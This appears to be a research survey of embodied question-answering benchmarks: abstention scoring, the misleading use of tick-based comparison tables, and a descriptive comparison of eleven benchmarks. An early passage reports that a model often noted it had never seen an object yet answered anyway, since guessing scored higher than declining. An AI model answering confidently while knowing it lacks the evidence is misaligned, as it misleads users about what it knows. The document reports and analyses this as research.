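Of the 962 questions, 63 have no answer, because Liu and colleagues removed every photograph that shows the object in question. The total score is

S = (1 − *u*) × AR × Sel + *u* × Rej

where *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, AR is the share of answerable questions that the model attempts, Sel is its score on those attempts, and Rej is the share of unanswerable questions that it declines. Here *u* is 63/962, or about 6.5%.

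Claude Opus attempted every answerable question, scored 79.2% on them and declined none of the unanswerable ones:

0.935 × 1.000 × 0.792 + 0.065 × 0 = 0.740

GPT-6.1 Terra was more accurate when it answered, at 87.1%, and it declined 84.1% of the unanswerable questions. But it attempted only 60.8% of the answerable ones:

0.935 × 0.608 × 0.871 + 0.065 × 0.841 = 0.550

Never declining cost Opus at most 6.5 points, while Terra's caution cost it far more. This ranking depends on how rare unanswerable questions are. If the models' rates stayed the same, the scores at the 32.4% found in the AbstainEQA survey would be:

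| Model | 6.5% unanswerable | 32.4% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1% | 63.0% |

The order reverses. Sol would overtake Opus once about 19% of the questions were unanswerable, and Terra would do so at about 24%.

Opus often had the information it needed to decline to answer. In 37.4% of its episodes, it noted that it had never seen an object and answered anyway, in one case writing "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". Guessing usually scores higher than declining under this formula, as under OpenEQA's. On the oracle route, where the missing object was the only thing it had not seen, Opus declined only nine of the 63 unanswerable questions.

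## What comparison tables of these benchmarks show

Benchmark papers usually include a table that compares rival benchmarks, with a tick or cross for each feature. The table in *Beyond the Destination*, the EXPRESS-Bench paper, covers scanned homes, recorded routes, marked targets and free-form answers, and EXPRESS-Bench is the only benchmark with a tick for every feature. Liu and colleagues' table for ActSpace-Bench covers the starting view, abstention, random walks and oracle routes, and there EXPRESS-Bench has a cross for every feature.

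### From positions to ticks

Das and colleagues compared EmbodiedQA with earlier tasks in a diagram instead of a tick table. Its three axes are vision, from a single image to video; language, from a single question to dialogue; and action, from a passive observer to an active agent. Answering questions about pictures combines vision and language, visual navigation combines vision and action, and following commands in a fully visible toy world combines language and action. EmbodiedQA combines all three. The diagram also shows a limitation of EmbodiedQA, which is at the low end of the language axis because it has one question and no dialogue.

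A tick in a comparison table can't show where a benchmark falls on a scale. *Talk the Walk* (de Vries, Shuster and colleagues, 2018) compares tasks on similar dimensions, but in a table. In its task, a "tourist" sees street photographs of New York but has no map, and a "guide" has the map and knows the destination but can't see the tourist. The table lists EmbodiedQA as having simulated perception, scripted language and no dialogue, and Talk the Walk as having real perception, human language and dialogue.

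The label "Real" describes the photographs that people saw when they played Talk the Walk. Models barely beat chance at recognising landmarks in those photographs, so for the main experiments de Vries and colleagues gave the tourist model a list of the landmarks at each corner. In their baseline for the full task, the tourist walked at random. These experiments therefore did not test the real perception and purposeful action that the benchmark includes.

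The nearest thing to a table with CLEVR, EmbodiedQA and IQA side by side comes from Thomason and colleagues, who introduced the navigation dialogues of CVDN. Some of its entries are:

| Benchmark | Language | Ambiguous request | What the system sees | Both speakers share the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | One question | No | Static | Not applicable |
| CLEVR-Dialog | Two-sided dialogue | No | Static | Yes |
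| EmbodiedQA and IQA (one row) | One question | No | Changing | Not applicable |
| Talk the Walk | Two-sided dialogue | No | Changing | No |
| CVDN | Two-sided dialogue | Yes | Changing | Yes |

This table is informative about dialogue, but "changing" covers both walking past a fridge and opening it. The table in *HandMeThat* (2023), on communication between people and robots, has columns for object interaction and for skills such as social reasoning, but its rows are instruction, dialogue and text-game benchmarks such as ALFRED and TEACh. Xu and colleagues' table for IVRE includes CLEVR, with a cross in all four columns (interactive, temporal, uncertainty and few-shot). The table in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) has a "multimodal" column. None of these tables has columns for all three of interactivity, multimodality and multi-round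 structure.

A table comparing these benchmarks would still need to define its terms. Biancofiore and colleagues call a question-answering system multi-round if the user and the system can refine an answer over several exchanges, whether or not the system remembers earlier ones, and their example of such a system is stateless. They call an interface multimodal if it handles several ways of communicating at once, such as speech and clicks. EmbodiedQA would not be multimodal by that definition, because its questions come only as text. But Peng and colleagues would presumably mark it as multimodal, since their table does so for the household benchmarks with images and not for the text-based ALFWorld.

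Grouping benchmarks in prose can blur the same distinctions. Yang and Fernando discuss EQA-MX and DialFRED under one heading, "Multimodal and interactive settings". In DialFRED, an agent can ask for clarification during household tasks. EQA-MX includes gestures, but the system that answers its questions cannot move or ask anything.

### What a tick hides

In the OpenEQA paper, Majumdar and colleagues compare benchmarks in a table with eight columns: colour images, depth, camera data, open vocabulary, real scenes, recorded video, active agents and scoring by a language model. EQA v1 and IQA have the same four ticks, for colour, depth, camera data and active agents. The table doesn't show that IQA's agent can open objects such as fridges while EQA v1's can't, because the "active" column doesn't distinguish opening an object from walking up to it.

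The ticks for depth and camera data are also misleading. At test time, EmbodiedQA's agent had only colour images and no information about its position, and IQA's agent had to estimate distances itself. The ticks probably mean that the simulators, House3D and AI2-THOR, can supply these data.

Two other papers rate the same pair of benchmarks differently:

| Paper | EQA v1 | IQA | Which looks stronger |
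|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Four ticks of eight | The same four | Neither |
| *Beyond the Destination* | Ticks for recorded routes and target points | No ticks | EQA v1 |
| Shridhar and colleagues (ALFRED) | No state changes or interaction | Both | IQA |

All three ratings are defensible because each paper has a different focus. Shridhar and colleagues' table is the most useful for distinguishing the two, since it was designed to show how an agent can change a room. It still has a cross for IQA under "movable objects", because IQA's designers could move objects but its agent couldn't.

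A tick may also apply to only part of a benchmark. OpenEQA has one for active agents, but only about a third of its questions involve them. A cross isn't always a weakness. EQA v1 has one for scoring by a language model, which it doesn't need because its answers come from a fixed list.

### When two tables disagree

Majumdar and colleagues' table lists OpenEQA as active. *EmbodiedExploreGym*, a November 2026 paper, gives it a tick for free navigation, which according to the caption means that at least one task or setting has the feature. Cheng and colleagues, who made EMBODIEDEVAL, gave OpenEQA a cross for navigation because they group it with benchmarks that ask about first-person images or videos "without interacting with environments". That is right for OpenEQA's memory setting but overlooks its active one.

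The same dataset can therefore get a cross from Cheng and colleagues and a tick in *EmbodiedExploreGym*. *EmbodiedExploreGym* at least states its convention, but its ticks can suggest a combination of features that a benchmark lacks. Its table gives OpenEQA ticks for both memory and free navigation, yet no OpenEQA system receives a recorded tour and then explores further.

Sometimes the disagreement is about whether a feature is good. Cheng and colleagues count a discrete action space, where a model picks each action from a list, as an advantage because it suits models such as GPT-4o. Peng and colleagues class discretised actions and high-level commands as "non-native" because they skip skills that a robot needs. In their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, a model has to state how many metres to move and how many degrees to turn. EMBODIEDEVAL therefore gets a tick for being discrete in Cheng and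 colleagues' table and a cross for not being native in Peng and colleagues' table. The choice of action space affects difficulty. When models had to find an object and line up a crosshair with it, the best of the 15 models Peng and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, succeeded only 34.6% of the time.

Islam and colleagues' comparison table for EQA-MX distinguishes two meanings of "embodied". EmbodiedQA and EQA-MX both get a tick in the "embodied" column, but with different symbols, which the caption explains. EmbodiedQA's symbol means that an agent moves through a place, and EQA-MX's means that a person gestures.

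Other entries are harder to justify:

- Liu and colleagues gave ESI-Bench a cross for an oracle condition, although Hong and colleagues' experiments included one.
- They also gave EXPRESS-Bench a cross for a random condition, although its paper reports an agent that explores at random. They may have counted only random walks of the same length as the model's own exploration.
- *EmbodiedExploreGym* has a cross for ALFRED under vague instructions, defined to include underspecified ones. Shridhar and colleagues say that ALFRED's language is underspecified.
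- The same table has a tick for ALFRED under free navigation "in continuous space", although ALFRED's agent moves on a grid.
- Shelton and colleagues list 1.8 points as the gain from vision on EQA v1. Ilinykh and colleagues measured that figure on MP3D-EQA. Shelton and colleagues' text also swaps the scores of GPT-4 with and without images on OpenEQA, though the difference of 6.3 points is correct.

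### The only row without a cross

Twelve papers discussed here introduce a benchmark and compare it with others in a table of this kind: the papers on Talk the Walk, CVDN, ALFRED, IVRE, HandMeThat, EQA-MX, OpenEQA, EMBODIEDEVAL, EXPRESS-Bench, NativeEmbodied, ActSpace-Bench and EmbodiedExploreBench. In all twelve tables, the new benchmark has the only row without a cross.

This doesn't require any dishonesty. Researchers build a benchmark because they think existing ones lack something, and they choose columns to show what that is. But the same benchmarks do much worse when someone else chooses the columns:

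| Benchmark | In its own table | In later tables |
|---|---|---|
| Talk the Walk | No crosses | Crosses for ambiguous requests and a shared view (CVDN) |
| ALFRED | No crosses | 3 ticks of 8 (EMBODIEDEVAL), 1 of 4 (NativeEmbodied), 3 of 10 (EmbodiedExploreBench) |
| OpenEQA | 8 ticks of 8 | 4 of 8 (EMBODIEDEVAL), 3 of 10 (EmbodiedExploreBench) |
| EMBODIEDEVAL | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 (NativeEmbodied), 6 of 10 (EmbodiedExploreBench) |
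| EXPRESS-Bench | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 (ActSpace-Bench) |

Some columns have a tick only for the benchmark that the paper introduces, such as abstention in the ActSpace-Bench table and "decoupled" tasks, which test single skills separately, in the NativeEmbodied table. No other benchmark in these tables can therefore have a tick in every column. OpenEQA's table has no such column, so its claim to novelty is its combination of features.

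EmbodiedExploreBench, the set of tasks in *EmbodiedExploreGym*, has the most features ticked, with ten. It contains 307 tasks in 11 3D scenes, some of which join indoor and outdoor areas. A model receives images from a first-person camera, moves by calling software tools, and gets information from virtual characters. Each task has between 2 and 11 subtasks, with an average of 4.72. A model has up to 100 rounds of decisions.

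| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of subtasks completed | Memory tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 78.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.5% | 74.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.2% | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.8% | 69.6% | 28.9% |

These results are more informative than the ticks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more of the subtasks than GPT-6.1 Sol but finished slightly fewer whole tasks, and the models differ far more in their memory scores than in their overall scores. The published percentages imply that 52 of the 307 tasks are in the memory and state tracking category, so a model that failed all of them could still score up to 83%.

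Several of the ten ticks also need qualifying. For free navigation, the model chooses where to go, but the tools plan the route and carry it out. To approach an object in view, the model draws a box around it, and the tool calculates where to stand. For dialogue, the model writes its own messages, but the characters reply from a script once the model is close enough. This design is sensible for testing planning, but it tests little of the route-following that took up most of EmbodiedQA.

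### From more ticks to a broader test

Authors often draw a conclusion about quality from their table. *Beyond the Destination*, for example, refers to its table in saying that EXPRESS-Bench offers "superior coverage compared to OpenEQA". Spelled out, the inference from ticks to breadth is:

1. A tick means that a benchmark has the feature named at the top of the column.
2. If a benchmark has a feature, a system needs the matching ability to score well.
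3. Different columns stand for different abilities of roughly equal importance.
4. So a benchmark with more ticks tests more abilities.

Premise 1 fails in places, as the entries for ALFRED show, but researchers can fix that with clearer definitions and more careful checking. Premise 3 is also doubtful. In OpenEQA's table, the columns for depth and camera data have identical entries in all nine rival rows, so counting both columns counts the same distinction twice. The column for colour images has a tick in every row, so it doesn't separate any of the benchmarks. MMBench, a set of questions about images, and EQA v1 have four ticks each, although only EQA v1 has an agent that moves.

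The argument fails at premise 2, which no definition can repair because whether a system needs an input is an experimental result. Blind models answered about half of EQA v1's questions correctly, and the agent in *Answering Without Arriving* matched its blind control without reaching a target. PQB-EQA, the Minecraft benchmark, would earn only two of OpenEQA's eight ticks, for colour images and active agents, or three if its recordings of human players count as video. Yet images added about five times as many points there as on OpenEQA's active questions. The two comparisons use different models and scoring, but such a large difference in favour of the benchmark with fewer ticks is hard to reconcile with premise 2.

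Adding features to a benchmark can make it worse at measuring any one of them. If an agent has to open a cupboard, remember what was inside and tell someone about it, but fails to open the cupboard, its score doesn't measure its memory or language.

### What the tables are good for

Comparison tables are still useful for the more modest purpose of locating a gap. When de Vries and colleagues built Talk the Walk, existing dialogue benchmarks had passive observers and existing navigation benchmarks had no dialogue. Their table showed this by comparing Talk the Walk with four other benchmarks, without relying on the number of ticks each one received.

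The tables also help readers choose a benchmark. Someone who wants to test memory for a pair of smart glasses can use the recorded-video column in OpenEQA's table, and someone whose robot has to open cupboards can use the state-changes column in ALFRED's. A cross is more useful than a tick here, because a benchmark that really has no dialogue can't test it, while one that has dialogue may or may not test it well.

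Labels and numbers often tell readers more than ticks. *Aligning Cyber Space with Physical World* (2024), a survey, labels IQA's dataset "Interactive EQA", HM-EQA "Active EQA" and SQA3D "QA only", which distinguishes cases that OpenEQA's table groups together. *EgoOmniWorld* (2026), a benchmark of first-person videos with sound, reports that 46.9% of its 24,166 items need only the picture, 15.4% only the sound, and 37.7% both. Single questions make up 82.1% of the items and connected dialogues 17.9%, and nearly all the dialogues are two or three turns long. An ordinary comparison table would reduce these figures to one tick for audio and one for multi-turn.

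### Eleven benchmarks compared

The table below uses descriptions instead of ticks and lists the inputs a benchmark supplies separately from those that experiments have shown to matter. Gains are in percentage points. An evidence control is a condition that changes or checks the evidence a system has, such as a blind baseline or an oracle route. OpenEQA has two rows because its settings differ in almost every column.

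| Benchmark | What the agent's actions change | Inputs supplied, besides the question | Inputs shown to be needed | Sense of multi-round | Evidence controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Nothing | One image | The image, most clearly for questions about attributes | None | Question-only model |
| CLEVR-Dialog | Nothing | One image, a caption, earlier dialogue | Earlier dialogue (65.9% without it, 98.1% with it) | Connected questions | Question-only model |
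| EQA-MX | Nothing | Three camera views, gestures | Gestures, on some tasks | None | Scenes without a person |
| OpenEQA, memory | Nothing | Colour images, depth, camera positions | Images (+16); removing coordinates from a scene graph made little difference | None | Question-only model |
| OpenEQA, active | The view | Colour images, depth, camera positions | Images (+6) | Many steps | Question-only model |
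| EQA v1 | The view | Colour images | Images, when the route is given (+6 to +15) | Many steps | Question-only model, shortest route |
| MT-EQA | The view | Colour images | Images (53.7% from text alone, 82.9% with ideal views) | Many steps | Question-only models, ideal route and views |
| EXPRESS-Bench | The view | Images from a simulator | Unclear (59.2% from the question alone, 64.0% for the best explorer) | Many steps | Question-only model, random explorer, check against the final image |
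| PQB-EQA | The view | Screenshots | Images (+32) | Many steps | Two places per question, text-only model, human player's route |
| ActSpace-Bench | The view | Photographs, log of movements | Images (+27 to +48 on the ideal route, for six leading models) | Several questions after one exploration | No images, random walk, ideal route, unanswerable questions |
| IQUAD V1 (IQA) | Doors and drawers | Colour images | Images (guessing level without them) | Many steps | Correct labels, distances and routes; question hidden from the planner |
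| MG-VQA | Positions of objects | Images, tools for locating objects | Grasping and pushing (GPT-6 Astra: 42.5% without, 83.0% with) | Many steps | Policy that never looks, models without the arm |

Only CLEVR-Dialog has connected questions, though Liu and colleagues logically linked some of ActSpace-Bench's questions about the same exploration to check whether a model's answers agree. No row shows that a system needs depth, and on MP3D-EQA, models with point clouds as their only visual input did no better than models given only the question text.

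Other groups added most of the controls for EQA v1 after its release, while PQB-EQA and ActSpace-Bench included theirs from the start. Yu and colleagues did this early, testing several question-only models on MT-EQA before releasing it. IQUAD V1 is less tightly controlled than its blind scores suggest. Shelton and colleagues found that only 5 of its 128 questions were equally likely to be true or false, so its answers are balanced overall but not for most individual questions.

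The column for inputs shown to be needed also depends on which models researchers have tried, because a model with better vision can gain more from the same images. On OpenEQA's recorded tours, GPT-4V scored 16 points more than the blind GPT-4, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 43 points more, although part of Gemini's lead may come from better guessing.
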